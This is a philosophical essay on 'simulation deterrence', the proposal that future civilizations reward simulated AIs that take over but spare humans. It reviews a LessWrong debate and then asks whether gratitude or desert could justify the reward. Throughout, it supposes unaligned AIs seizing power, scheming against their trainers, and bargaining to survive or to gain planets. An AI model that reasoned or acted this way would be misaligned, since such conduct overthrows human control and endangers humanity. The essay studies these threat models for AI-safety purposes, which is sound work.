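# Gratitude and desert as reasons to reward AIs that spared humanity

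## The proposal to reward AIs that spare humanity, and the doubt about promises

Simulation deterrence is a proposed way to give a powerful AI a reason to leave humans alive after they have lost control of it. A later civilization that had safely survived the invention of such AIs would simulate worlds in which an AI seizes power, and would reward the simulated AIs that let people live. A real AI that had just seized power could not rule out that it was in one of these simulations, so it would have something to gain by sparing the people around it. Writers on AI risk have argued over versions of the idea since 2007.

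Most of the argument has been about whether the AI would take the possibility seriously and whether the calculations would favour sparing anyone. But the scheme also depends on the people who are supposed to give the reward. By then they would be safe, their moral views might be very different from those of anyone alive today, and no court could make them give it. If a promise from the 2020s doesn't matter to them, they will reward the AI only if they have some other reason to. They might feel grateful to it for sparing humans, think it deserves something, or care about how its life goes.

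### Why an AI might take power, and why it might hesitate

An unaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers intended. Developers train modern systems instead of writing out their goals, and nobody can yet reliably tell what a finished system will pursue by inspecting it. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), humans are unlikely to find out whether an AI has the right goals until after they have deployed it. That may be too late if the AI is a superintelligence, meaning one far more capable than any human.

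Such an AI need not hate anyone. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that wants the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible and has no feelings about people. It would still have a motive to take over. As *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes, many writers have argued that power, resources and the ability to survive help with almost any goal. The maximizer could make more paperclips if it controlled the world's factories than if it took orders, and humans who can switch it off could stop it from making any more.

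Humans might avoid catastrophe even if an AI is far more powerful than they are and indifferent to them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* describes the conditions under which this could happen: humans can impose credible sanctions on the AI, rival AIs compete for what humans produce, or the AI has a long-term stake in humanity's future. The outlook is worst when none of these conditions holds. Simulation deterrence is an attempt to give the AI a stake in that case, through its doubt about which world is the real one.

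This doubt builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "simulation argument", which holds that at least one of three claims is true: nearly all civilizations die out before they can run detailed simulations of people like their ancestors, nearly all those that could run them choose not to, or people with experiences like ours are almost certainly living in a simulation. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom finds no very strong evidence for or against any of the three and gives each a non-negligible probability.

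Few people live differently after reading the argument that they might be in a simulation. Rolf Nelson (2007) conceded this in *Non-technical Introduction to the AI Deterrence Problem*, then asked whether an AI would dismiss the argument too. The images from its camera might be fake, and the user typing to it might be another AI. It has read about France and Mexico but never visited either, and for all it can tell, they are as fictional as Mordor. An AI has more reason than a person to worry about this, because everything it knows came through channels that someone else built and could have faked.

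### What Matolcsi proposed

The fullest version of the proposal appeared on 29 September 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where members often write about AI risk. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) starts from the hopeful assumption that humanity, or a civilization much like it, builds a superintelligence that shares its goals and, with its help, spreads across a large part of the universe. This later, benevolent civilization is called the rewarding civilization, and it decides how to treat an AI that spared humans.

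It spends a small fraction of its resources on simulating many societies that are about to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can reason about as broadly as a person. The simulations only have to fool a young AI that is just clever enough to take over its world and has not yet had time to build anything much cleverer, rather than a mature superintelligence. If computer simulations prove too crude, Matolcsi would instead use real planets, where life evolves and builds AI while tiny robots keep watch.

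In some of these worlds an unaligned AI takes over, and the simulators look for what Matolcsi calls the approved behaviour. The AI stabilizes the world and prevents anyone from building another dangerous AI, but otherwise does the humans no harm. It then rewrites its own code so that it can never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, stepping in only to stop them from wiping themselves out with new technology. It must do this before it becomes intelligent or well informed enough to work out whether its world is a simulation. The timing matters because an AI that binds itself while still in doubt stays bound after the doubt has gone, so if it turns out to live in the real world, the real humans are safe from it.

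If the simulators approve of the AI's behavior, they check that its self-modification is sound, reveal themselves, and give it ten planets in the real universe, which it can use for anything except torturing sentient beings. An AI that killed some people on its way to power would get less than one that left them alone. If the AI starts to harm the humans, or tries to test whether it is in a simulation before it has bound itself, the simulators stop it, and the best it can then expect is a server to run on.

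A sparing AI is one that could have killed or disempowered humans, or believed it could, and did not. The floor is what the rewarding civilization gives every AI, including one that harmed humans. In this proposal, the floor is roughly the server. The extra reward is what a sparing AI receives above the floor, which here is the ten planets. Only the extra reward gives an AI an incentive to spare humans, because it gets the floor whatever it does.

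A paperclip maximizer that spares humanity gives up one planet, the Earth, if its world is real, and gains ten if its world is a simulation. Provided that the simulators do give the reward, sparing humanity yields more planets in expectation if the AI puts the chance of being in such a simulation above one in eleven. Matolcsi thinks an AI would put the chance well above that, because a successful civilization could run enough simulations for simulated takeovers to outnumber real ones. An AI that cares mainly about its own survival should be even easier to persuade, because it has little use for another planet and a strong preference against being switched off.

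Despite the talk of bamboozling in his title, Matolcsi says the proposal involves no trick. People in the worlds where things went well give up planets they could have filled with happy lives, to save people in the worlds where things went badly. Matolcsi grants that giving up ten planets in one world to save one in another is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, someone who wants the sum of wellbeing to be as large as possible. He favours it anyway because he does not want his friends and their children to be killed.

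Matolcsi says he wrote the post mainly because an AI that seizes power may well have read it. The AI would learn that some humans sincerely intend to run the simulations and reward AIs that spare humanity, and could infer that people in luckier civilizations had intended the same. He adds that he will put a lot of his own resources into the plan if he lives to see that future, and encourages others to do so too. The pledge is therefore meant both to motivate people in that future to give the reward and to convince the AI that they will.

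### Earlier versions

Matolcsi traces the idea to messages that Nelson posted on a mailing list in 2007. Nelson promised publicly that if humanity ever built a friendly AI, he would have it recreate the rogue AI that might have been built instead, and test the copy in a simulation. Turchin (2021) retells the plan in *Message to Any Future AI*. In this version, a copy that destroyed its simulated humanity would be turned off, so a real rogue AI, unable to tell whether it was the copy, would hold back from destroying humanity. Nelson soon came across a precedent in a 2004 philosophy paper by Adam Elga about a villain called Dr. Evil. Elga had concluded that a rational agent in a similar predicament should let himself be deterred, though Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with the conclusion.

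Bostrom discussed a version of the proposal in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name "anthropic capture". *Superintelligence 13*, part of a reading guide to the book, lists it among the methods for controlling what an AI does. The AI thinks it might be in a simulation and tries to behave in ways the simulators would reward. Turchin addressed a text to future AIs, giving them about forty arguments for keeping humans alive. He also noted a weakness in Nelson's plan, since the rogue AI may not believe Nelson would ever have a friendly AI. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) makes a related proposal that involves no gift. In it, the AI protects humans because harming them could lead whoever runs the simulation to end it.

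Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the best-known sceptic, replied under Matolcsi's post that the surviving branches of humanity probably couldn't offer the AI enough. They would have too many doomed populations to rescue, he argued, and too many rivals bidding for the AI's favour.

Nelson had also seen a danger that people able to deliver the reward might be unwilling to. His "Open Promise" of November 2007 committed its signatories to carry out whichever helpful promise a later AI judged they should have made, using no more than a hundred-thousandth of their resources. It exempted them from anything that society considered blatantly unethical after superintelligence arrived, so later moral opinion could override even this pledge. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) added a "credibility gap" to his list of possible failures. People might not want to honour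 obligations taken on before the transition, or they might fulfil a vague pledge in some trivial and convenient way that helped no one.

### Can anyone promise this?

Matolcsi made his commitment because of the same worry. He explained in the comments that he is afraid of an AI killing everyone he knows and loves, so giving up a sliver of the universe to prevent it seems an obviously good deal. But if he and his friends are fine a million years from now, he will be asked to give up ten good planets in what will then seem a strange trade that benefits no one he can meet. He suspects that his future self, comfortable and with time to think, will decide he is a total utilitarian after all. He describes the commitment as "yelling at my future self" to hand over the planets anyway.

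Two of the commenters objected, for different reasons. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, advised against committing to the scheme. He recommended committing only to think carefully about the argument once the transition is over, and to carry out the scheme if it still seems good. The scheme is a form of acausal trade, in which the parties never communicate and each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. Shlegeris warned that such trade could be "really scary" and that strong promises made before anyone understands it could turn out badly.

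Matolcsi agreed that he should not make a blanket commitment, because nobody yet knows how to deal with blackmail in such bargains. But a promise merely to think carefully did not reassure him, because careful thought by someone with nothing at stake was what he feared. He suggested promising to go through with the scheme if it turned out to have no serious further downsides, and if its benefits and drawbacks were still roughly what they had seemed to be in 2024. Shlegeris would let the later person decide by his own judgment, whereas Matolcsi would let new facts release him from the promise but not, it seems, new values.

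Wei Dai, known on the forum for his work on decision theory, doubted that people today can do anything that would bind them after the transition. If they can't, the original argument is much weaker, because nobody knows whether later humans will choose to run the scheme. He asked why Matolcsi's future self would honour a pledge that amounts to one agent yelling at another to do something the second doesn't want to do. Similarly, a child could order its adult self to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, but the adult would just ignore the order.

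Matolcsi conceded that he could not bind anyone, and then took over the example. Let the child solemnly resolve to spend one hundred-millionth of its adult wealth on action figures. He thinks that promise would usually be kept, and it is closer to what he is asking for. He has a point: most people would spend a few pennies to keep faith with the child they once were. (Another commenter, Ben Pace, had known adults to make commitments of this kind to themselves, though he thought it unusual and would not believe most people who said they would follow through.)

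Dai had two answers. First, he asked why the adult would pay at all. The adult might do so out of moral uncertainty, sensing that we may owe something to our former selves, but Dai expected that future people would probably not think so. Second, giving up a tiny fraction can still matter to the giver. A rich adult barely notices losing a hundred-millionth of a fortune because extra money brings less benefit the more one has. But for utilitarians who turn planets directly into happy lives, ten planets provide as many lives when they own a billion planets as when they own twenty.

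The second answer seems stronger to me, but it applies only to people who value resources in that way, and Matolcsi had already allowed for them in the post. A few people who lived through the transition could provide the whole reward from their own share of resources, as long as the future still lets people hold different opinions and act on them. The first answer is harder to rebut. The adult in the example at least remembers being the child, whereas most members of the rewarding civilization would never have made any promise and would see the pledge as the wish of strangers from long ago.

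Other commenters thought the scheme could work without certainty, or without a pledge. A commenter posting as avturchin observed that the young AI would also not know whether the later humans would reward it, so it would put the chance at one half and still take the deal. At those odds, a gift of ten planets is worth five on average, which is still more than one. But the figure of one half only expresses ignorance, and an AI that found Dai persuasive would have grounds for a lower estimate. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, thought a commitment unnecessary except under relatively narrow assumptions. Elsewhere under Matolcsi's post, he guessed that beings who evolved, as humans did, care a lot about not being exterminated and would often give up a moderate amount to rescue others. He was predicting what such beings would do and took no position on whether they should.

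Anthony DiGiovanni asked Dai why he expected his future self to stick to a demanding theory of rational choice that Dai had long favoured, even where doing so would leave him worse off. Dai answered that if his future self does follow the theory, it will be because he thinks it is the right thing to do, not because of any commitment. If the same is true of the ten planets, the plan should rest on whether the later people would think it right to hand them over, rather than on the promise.

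### Reasons that need no promise

A promise-based reason to reward an AI that spared humanity exists because someone promised the reward. If you tell a friend that you will help them move house on Saturday, your promise gives you a reason to turn up that you didn't have before. An unpromised reason would exist even if no one had promised anything.

Gratitude is the response you owe someone who has benefited you, usually out of goodwill. For example, a neighbour might drive you to hospital at three in the morning without any agreement that you'll do something in return. If they need a lift next month and you can't be bothered, you have still failed them.

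Desert is what someone merits because of what they did or are, whether or not any rule or pledge grants it. A student who writes the best essay in the year deserves the top mark even if the examiner loses the essay and gives the mark to someone else. This is true even if the examiner gained nothing from the essay, so a person can deserve something without being owed gratitude.

A welfare reason is a reason to treat a being well because its life can go well or badly for it. For example, someone who finds an injured dog by the road has a reason to take it to a vet simply because it is in pain, even though the dog has done nothing for them and has not earned their help.

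Matolcsi already gives reasons of this last kind in his post. He holds that we would have obligations to the simulated AIs, including those that refuse to cooperate, and that each of them should end up satisfied with having been created. These obligations are a reason to provide the server. The case for giving the ten planets rests on the pledge and on his hope that some people in the future will feel as he does.

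Whether the extra reward could have a firmer basis than a promise depends on two questions. Would the rewarding civilization owe it to an AI that spared humanity even if nobody had promised it? If so, could an AI deciding whether to spare humanity rely on that obligation more safely than on a promise?

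## Establishing which AI spared whom

You can only owe gratitude to someone who did something for you, or for someone whose obligations you have taken on. So to tell whether a civilization owes an AI anything for sparing humans, we have to know which AI spared which humans, and how those humans are related to the people giving planets as a reward. In ordinary life this is easy. If a neighbour drives you to hospital, you benefit and you buy the thank-you flowers. In the cases that Matolcsi and his commenters discuss, the people who benefit are often not the people who give the reward, and sometimes the two groups live in different worlds.

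### Five AIs that hold back

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi hopes that the humans and animals on a simulated Earth could be "p-zombies", which behave exactly like conscious beings but experience nothing, or else characters played by consenting actors from outside, so that nobody suffers for the sake of the test. If none of the simulated people is conscious, an AI that takes over this Earth and leaves them alone believes that billions of lives depend on it, although none do. This report calls that case the empty simulation.

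It may be impossible to fake a whole population without the AI noticing. In that case, called the peopled simulation, the people would be conscious, and Matolcsi thinks the simulators should give them an afterlife good enough that even those who suffered badly end up glad to have existed. His fallback of using real planets, under an artificial sky with fake stars, also counts as a peopled simulation, because people who evolved there would be as conscious as anyone else. The AI does spare people in a peopled simulation, but from less harm than it thinks, because the simulators will stop it once they notice it harming people, and anyone it has already killed will have an afterlife.

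In a lasting takeover, the AI seizes the real Earth, binds itself never to harm the humans, and stays in power. It was right about what was at stake, but no simulator ever appears to tell it so. As it spreads through space, it becomes more confident that its world is real, because simulators would be unlikely to build anything so large. The humans might well be grateful, but they live on one planet and the AI has everything else, so they have little to offer that it couldn't take.

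Humans might also regain control of the world. Matolcsi suggests that an AI that wants only to survive, or to finish some limited task, could build a successor that shares human goals and hand over power to it. In his simulations, an AI that did this would be certain to survive. One that left the humans alone would have a 50% chance, and one that harmed them needlessly would have at most a 25% chance. A real AI persuaded by these odds would return the real world to real people. It might not need their gratitude, because Matolcsi would let it build into the successor a rule that protects the original AI and leaves it room to finish its task. Without such a rule, the AI would depend on what the humans or their descendants chose to do.

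The last case is an early refusal: an AI that could have helped a takeover declines, and the takeover never happens. The possibility already has a place in debates about AI welfare. Delaney, in *Is AI welfare work puntable?*, counts "deals with early schemers" among the considerations that bear on whether such work can wait. (An AI schemes when it hides its real aims from the people training it.)

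Matolcsi also describes a simulated version of this, in which a highly capable AI decides not to scheme and lets its makers train it until it shares their goals. The simulators would save a copy of its code from before the training changed its values, revive the copy outside the simulation, and reward it at least as well as an AI that had seized the world and handed it over. He set this minimum reward because an AI might otherwise do better by taking over first.

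Without the saved copy, the AI that declined to take over would no longer exist to receive a reward. After training, the system has different goals and may not value what the earlier AI wanted. The same could happen after a real early refusal. Humans might also never learn of the refusal, or be unable to tell whether the takeover would have worked.

### The AI that gets the reward

Simulation deterrence rewards AIs in simulations, with or without people in them, but the lives it saves are in a lasting real-world takeover. The AI that receives ten planets never had power over the people who reward it, since they built its world and could stop it at any moment. The AI that did have power over real humans receives nothing, because nobody can reward an AI that has already won.

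The rewarding civilization may have had early refusals, but no AI ever took it over and then let it live, so its members have no such AI in their own history to be grateful to.

An AI that chooses to spare humanity in a simulation with no people in it is like a new shop assistant who hands in a wallet planted as a test. The shopkeeper stuffed the wallet with newspaper and left it on the floor. The shopkeeper has learned something good about the assistant and may decide to give them a bonus, but the assistant hasn't returned anyone's lost wallet.

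The rewards Matolcsi proposes also depend on what the AI thought it was doing. If the AI killed everyone but kept them running as computer copies, he would give it two planets instead of ten, and only if his superintelligent friends assured him that the copies had experiences like those of the physical people. In an empty simulation, the physical people had no experiences to begin with, so this condition makes sense only as a judgement about what the same behaviour would have done to real people. The same goes for his deduction for people killed on the way to power, since nobody really dies in an empty simulation. Basing the reward on what the AI thought it was doing may suit desert, but it is awkward for gratitude, which normally needs someone who benefited.

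The simulators could supply a beneficiary by making the simulated people conscious. Those people would then have reason to thank the AI, but the planets would belong to someone else. One person can thank another on a third person's behalf, as parents do when a stranger brings home their lost child. Such thanks would be odder if the parents had arranged for the child to get lost to see what the stranger would do.

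An empty simulation, one with people in it and a lasting takeover should all look the same to the AI while it is deciding. Matolcsi remarks that he knows he is conscious, but an AI looking at him has no way to know it. Since the AI can't tell these cases apart, perhaps the simulated AI should receive whatever the real one has earned, and there are several ways to argue for that.

### Thanking a stand-in

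The rewarding civilization could honour an AI it cannot reach by rewarding a simulated AI that it can. Suppose a stranger pulled your grandmother out of a river and left without giving a name. You might fittingly give some money to the local lifeboat crew, but the crew couldn't complain if you didn't, because your debt is to the stranger. Similarly, the wish to honour the unreachable AI would explain why a gift to the simulated AI is appropriate, but it wouldn't show that the simulated AI has any claim to the gift.

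It also assumes that there is a real AI for the simulated one to represent, but the scheme doesn't need one. Soares had objected that survivors would struggle to work out which AI took over their less lucky counterparts, since one might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi answered a similar objection by pointing out that the AI only has to think it is more likely than not to be in a human-run simulation. If so, the prospect of a reward for a simulated paperclip maximizer can restrain a real obelisk builder, though the two have little in common except their situation.

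The commenter avturchin suggested a way to restore the match. It depends on a great many civilizations, across a great many worlds, all simulating AIs. A model that fits no AI in one world would then fit an AI in another, and the errors would cancel out.

Soares also objected that simulators could not easily tell civilizations that had really existed and fallen from ones that merely looked plausible. He withdrew the objection after a private discussion with Matolcsi. The simulators could watch real alien species in their own region and wait for one to build a dangerous AI. Even if they worked from guesses, he conceded, a real AI should still accept the bargain as long as the simulations were convincing. This second point preserves the AI's incentive to accept the bargain, but it doesn't give the simulators a reason for gratitude, because a simulated AI based on a guess might represent an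 AI that never existed and never spared anyone.

### Counting two AIs as one decision

According to a more ambitious argument, the simulated AI and the real one are making a single decision. If they reason identically from identical evidence, and neither knows whether it is simulated, they will make the same choice. When the simulated AI decides to spare humans, it is in a sense deciding that real humans will live.

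Matolcsi applied similar reasoning to the people who pay, arguing that a decision by humans today to pay if they win is evidence that luckier civilizations will decide the same, so "our" decision helps save us. Soares compared this to a child who sees a fireman pull a woman out of a burning building and says he would do it too if he were that big and strong. The two may decide in slightly similar ways, Soares wrote, but "vanishingly little of the credit goes to the child". Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, thought the child should get no credit. He wrote that on the common-sense view, credit goes to whoever makes the decision, or perhaps to the algorithm they used, and never to others who run the same algorithm.

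In the discussion under his post, Matolcsi accepted the comparison if the rescuers are a distant and far more competent civilization, but rejected it if they are genetic copies of people alive today, whose decisions would be quite strongly correlated with ours.

A simulated AI has a better case than the child, who only says what he would do. The AI actually acted, permanently rewriting its own code in the belief that a planet was at stake. It resembles a firefighter who answers a call without knowing that it's a drill, while a colleague answers a real one. The brigade can be proud of both, but the family whose house was on fire will thank the one who came.

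Treating the two AIs' decisions as one also requires the AIs to be very much alike, and Matolcsi's simulators might deliberately make them differ. He suggests giving the simulated AI a smaller universe or a less competent humanity to deal with. He also considers tampering with its thinking so that it underestimates humanity's chances of success, though he is unsure whether that would be ethical. An AI altered in this way would hardly be making the same decision as the unsimulated one.

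Even if the simulated AI is a perfect copy of the other AI and shares the credit for saving real people, those people live in the other AI's world and aren't the ones handing over the planets.

### Paying for people in other worlds

Perhaps people in worlds where humanity kept control can reward AIs on behalf of people in worlds where an AI took over. Matolcsi describes this scheme as bailing out "our brothers in less fortunate worlds". According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe branches whenever a quantum event could go more than one way, and each outcome happens in some branch. If this is right, there may be branches where an AI took over and branches where humanity kept control, with many of the same people in both.

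Soares thought people in different branches would be either too close to help each other or too distant to care much. Branches that split off shortly before a takeover contain nearly the same people, who would most want to help, but almost all of those branches are doomed as well. Branches that split off long ago survive more often, but their inhabitants are more like distant cousins, and they have too many doomed populations to rescue.

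He put the point at which help becomes impossible at 75 quantum coin-flips. If survival depended on that many flips all landing the right way, the doomed branches would outweigh the surviving ones by roughly 4 × 10²² to one, and the survivors couldn't secure a single star for the others even by trading everything they owned. The figure was a threshold, not his estimate of the odds. He agreed that 75 flips would very likely be enough for survival if they began fifty years ago, because they could change who was born.

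Greenblatt was more hopeful about how much people would care. Many people over fifty would exist both in our branch and in one that split off 35 years ago, and would care about the other versions of themselves and their children. He guessed that they would care at least a tenth as much as if the branches had never diverged. Soares had seen how particular people can be about which branch they are in. A friend of his who lost a quantum coin toss for a treat mourned that a different person would get to eat it.

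Anthony DiGiovanni values only the real world for its own sake, and sees no independent reason to act as if he cared about worlds that don't exist. If the other worlds are mere possibilities, nobody in them was ever in danger, and nothing is owed for sparing them. Greenblatt thought the bargain could work even without a multiverse, if people follow the plan that would have seemed best before they learned how things turned out. That would be a reason to reward the AI, but not a reason for gratitude, since no AI has done anybody a favour.

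Even if the other worlds are real, the money goes to the wrong AI. The people in a lasting takeover owe thanks to the AI that rules them, but the lucky civilization pays a different one. If you owe your dentist £200 and I give £200 to mine, you still owe your dentist. Paying on behalf of others therefore works only if the simulated AI can already stand in for the real one, or share in its decision.

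### Paying the AI that kept people alive

The mismatch disappears if whoever gives the reward can reach the real AI. After his discussion with Matolcsi, Soares proposed that a civilization spreading through space could introduce itself to the AI, buy its makers for one star, and give the makers another, instead of hiding and giving the AI two stars if it gave one to its makers. If AIs can predict that somebody will want to buy their makers, they have a reason to keep them alive, or at least to save copies.

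Greenblatt gave a similar example with three planets in the same universe. Each has an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI, and each would give up a thousandth of its future resources to avoid extinction. They agree that any planet that keeps control will give resources to the AIs on the others in exchange for letting people live. A population then dies only if all three planets lose control, so its chance of extinction falls from one in two to one in eight. Soares doubted that competent planets would join such a pool with reckless ones. He said that people don't share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a tumour, and the smoker has to rely on charity.

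In both versions, the AI that receives the reward has actually kept somebody alive. Greenblatt thought that, under common-sense morality, it would be perfectly reasonable to rescue aliens who would have rescued us, but not acceptable to run simulations for this purpose. Matolcsi still wanted to also run some simulations, in case an AI eventually noticed that no friendly aliens were within reach.

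But the buyers are already giving something in return, and a shopper who pays for bread doesn't usually owe the baker a favour as well. The buyers also aren't the people the AI spared. Those people can provide the reward themselves only if they have regained control or the AI refused early on.

| Case | Agent | Risk the AI believed in | Real risk | Beneficiary | Possible payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
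| Empty simulation | Simulated AI that took over | Death or subjection of a whole population | None to any conscious human | Nobody | The simulators |
| Peopled simulation | Simulated AI that took over | Death or subjection of a whole population | Suffering and death until the simulators step in, with an afterlife to follow | The simulated people | The simulators |
| Lasting takeover | Real AI that stays in power | Human extinction, if the world is real | Human extinction | The real humans under its rule | Nobody, unless another civilization reaches the AI |
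| Recovered control | Real AI that took over and later lost or gave up power | Human extinction, if the world is real | Human extinction | The real humans and their descendants | The same humans and their descendants |
| Early refusal | Real AI that declined to help a takeover, possibly changed since by training | A takeover that might succeed with its help | Uncertain, since nobody saw the attempt | Everyone the takeover would have harmed | The same people and their descendants |

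## Judging whether gratitude is owed for being spared

Only two of the five cases, recovered control and early refusal, include people who gained from an AI's restraint and are free to give it much in return. Even these people may owe it nothing. A driver who stops at a red light spares the pedestrians in front of the car, and they don't thank the driver for it. An AI that leaves billions of people alive has done the same on a far larger scale, and it is not obvious that the scale changes what anyone owes.

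### When you owe someone gratitude

Tony Manela's *Gratitude*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes being grateful *that* something happened from being grateful *to* someone. If you are grateful that it didn't rain on your wedding day, you are simply glad, but if you are grateful to a stranger who saved your life, you also wish the stranger well and would help them if they were in trouble. People who survive an AI takeover will be glad to be alive, but that alone doesn't mean they owe the AI anything.

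Most philosophers think you can owe gratitude only to an agent, something that acts intentionally. On Manela's view, a prospector who thanks the mountain after striking gold is just pleased about the gold. But Manela accepts that we can be grateful to a dolphin, so an AI that can plan to take over the world and then rewrite its own code would presumably qualify.

The agent must also have benefited you, or at least tried to. Most writers accept that a failed attempt can be enough, because the same is true of blame. You can resent someone who shot at you and missed. Berkovski (2014), in *Gratitude, Self-Interest, and Love*, thinks you owe less when the attempt fails. If a friend sells shares to lend you money and a thief takes the money before it reaches you, you owe your friend something for the trouble, but less than if it had arrived.

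The benefactor's reasons matter too. John Simmons argued in 1979 that the help must be voluntary, so you owe no gratitude to a woman who helped you only because someone was holding a gun to her head. Manela adds that the benefactor must have meant to benefit you. Patrick Fitzgerald disagrees, arguing that the Dalai Lama should be grateful to the Chinese government because its persecution gave him a chance to become more virtuous. Manela answers that the Dalai Lama can value the opportunity without being grateful to people who were trying to harm him.

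Fred Berger held in 1975 that gratitude is a response to benefits given out of a desire to help, and Simmons likewise excluded benefits given out of self-interest. Few philosophers insist that the desire to help must be the only motive, since people nearly always have several. But Roslyn Weiss holds that if someone helps you in order to be able to demand a return later, the help is a loan, whatever other motives the helper had.

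Philosophers also disagree about whether you owe people gratitude for doing their duty. A.D.M. Walker, Claudia Card, David Heyd and Weiss hold that you don't. Simmons thinks you owe it to a good Samaritan even if stopping to help was the Samaritan's duty. Segal (2025), in *Gratitude for What We Are Owed*, also rejects the rule, arguing that it fails for duties that require you to take up another person's aims as your own. If you are trained in water rescue and see a swimmer drowning nearby, you must try to save them, and by doing so you show them goodwill, for which they owe you thanks. You can fulfil other duties, such as respecting someone's bodily autonomy or not deceiving them, without any goodwill, and Segal thinks nobody owes you thanks for doing either.

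Not killing people seems to belong with these last examples. If so, an AI that merely leaves humans alone has earned nothing from them, however many it spares.

### Whether not harming people earns thanks

Smilansky (1997) defended the opposite view in *Should I Be Grateful to You for Not Harming Me?*. He pointed out that getting people not to harm each other is a central goal of morality, yet hardly anyone thinks people deserve anything for doing no harm. He claimed that every argument against being grateful to them fails. Most philosophers think a benefactor has to do something, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists only Smilansky and Kant as notable exceptions. According to the encyclopedia, Smilansky claims only that you should sometimes be grateful to a person for not harming you, for instance when their restraint went beyond their duty or took effort and sacrifice.

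The limits help answer the objection that nobody deserves thanks for doing their duty. Suppose a captured soldier resists torture long enough for her companions to reach safety. She has done only her duty, which was to stay silent. Her companions surely still owe her thanks, because of what she suffered to do it.

A more practical worry is that the thanks would never end. Everyone you pass in the street today will refrain from pushing you under a bus. But the conditions for gratitude also affect how much of it you owe, and a passer-by who never thought of pushing you has given up nothing. Some mild goodwill towards the crowd would cover it. Besides, you didn't push any of them either, so you are even. This wouldn't work for an AI that has taken over, because the humans under its rule can't harm it and their restraint is worth nothing to it. (They did refrain from deleting it while they still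 could, though probably because they had no idea what it was planning.)

When passers-by don't attack you, they aren't thinking of your good. An AI that worked out how to kill everyone and then decided against it has at least considered the people it spared, but perhaps only as an obstacle.

Later writers partly agree with Smilansky. In *Gratitude, Rights, and Moral Standouts*, McConnell (2017) argues that you can owe someone gratitude even for a benefit you had a right to, if they did their duty when most others in their position fail to. If nearly every AI that could seize power would kill humans, one that spared them would stand out in this way. But it would no longer stand out if simulation deterrence worked, since most AIs would then spare humans.

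Segal leaves open whether such standouts earn gratitude, but he describes one act of restraint that does. A woman once saved a man's life, and the two have not met since. He now owns a business and is about to open a shop that would ruin her business. She asks him not to, and he gives up slightly higher profits to spare her. He owed her this restraint, and she now owes him thanks because he did it for her sake. But competitors are normally free to harm each other in this way, whereas nobody is normally free to kill people.

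If Smilansky's claim holds without limits, humans owe a little gratitude to every AI that leaves them alone, including those that never had the chance to do anything else. The limited claim is more useful here because it makes how much gratitude is owed depend on what the AI gave up. In Matolcsi's scheme, the AI gives up one planet out of all those it could reach, which is not much compared with what the soldier went through.

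### The lives that bandits give

Mark Antony accused Cicero of ingratitude. Cicero had sided with Pompey against Caesar in the civil war, and when he returned to Italy after Pompey's defeat in 48 BC, Antony could have killed him at Brundisium but didn't. Four years later, in the second *Philippic*, Cicero replied that bandits do people the same favour when they boast of having given life to everyone they haven't murdered. If this were a real favour, he argued, the men who killed Caesar could never have won such glory, because Caesar had spared them too. He said he was less pleased to be alive than appalled that Antony could have killed him and got away with it. Even if it was a favour, he added, he couldn't be expected to keep quiet about the ruin of the republic for fear of seeming ungrateful.

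About a century later, Seneca discussed one of those killers in *On Benefits*. Caesar had pardoned Brutus after the same war, and Brutus then helped to assassinate him. Seneca thought the assassination was a serious political mistake. He also thought Brutus had been right to accept his life from Caesar but did not have to regard him as a father for it, because Caesar was in a position to spare him only through having done wrong. Seneca wrote that a man who doesn't kill you hasn't saved you, and that Caesar had given Brutus not a benefit but a discharge, the word Romans also used for letting a beaten gladiator leave the arena alive.

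Cicero and Seneca object to the baseline, the situation against which someone measures a benefit. Suppose the future is worth 100 to humans if no AI takes over, 60 if one takes over and lets them live on Earth, and 0 if it kills them. Being spared leaves them 60 better off than being killed, but 40 worse off than if the AI had never seized power. An AI that asks for gratitude is using being killed as the baseline, but that outcome was possible only because of the AI.

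The baseline of 100 is also wrong when the AI is not the only danger. The behaviour Matolcsi approves of includes stopping anyone from building another dangerous AI. Suppose that without the takeover there was a 50% chance that some other AI would have killed everyone. Humanity's prospects were then worth only 50, so the AI's rule leaves people better off by 10. On these figures, they gain whenever the chance of another AI killing everyone was above 40%. They could be grateful to the AI for protecting them, if that is what it meant to do. But it would have wanted to suppress its rivals for its own sake anyway, as a gangster keeps other gangs off his street.

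An AI also has an excuse that Caesar lacked. It did not choose to exist, and its makers gave it the goals that led it to seize power, even if by accident. In a simulation, those makers also decide on the reward. They built the AI to see whether it would threaten anyone, so they can hardly refuse to thank it on the ground that it should not have done so. This weakens the complaint against the AI, but the simulators still have not received a benefit to be grateful for.

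An early refusal largely avoids the problem, because an AI that declines to join a takeover hasn't put anyone in danger. It is closer to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile alarm to be false in 1983, than to Caesar. It is still unclear what the refusal should be compared with. If the takeover needed this AI's help to succeed, it would also have failed if the AI had never existed, and on that comparison the AI did nobody any good. But its makers would probably have built another AI instead, and if that one would have joined the takeover, people have good reason to be glad that they got this one.

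### An AI that spares people to be on the safe side

If an AI seizes power and spares people only in the hope of getting the ten planets, Berger and Simmons would say that nobody owes it gratitude, because it acted out of self-interest. Weiss would say it was making a loan. Insofar as it acted from fear of the simulators, it also resembles the woman with a gun to her head.

An essay in The Hedgehog Review (2001) also distinguishes gratitude, which is a response to goodwill, from rights, which can be enforced against people who have no goodwill. Its example is the integration of the University of Mississippi, where white people gave way to force when the federal government sent in the National Guard. Black students got what they had a right to, and it would be strange to say they owed thanks to those who gave way.

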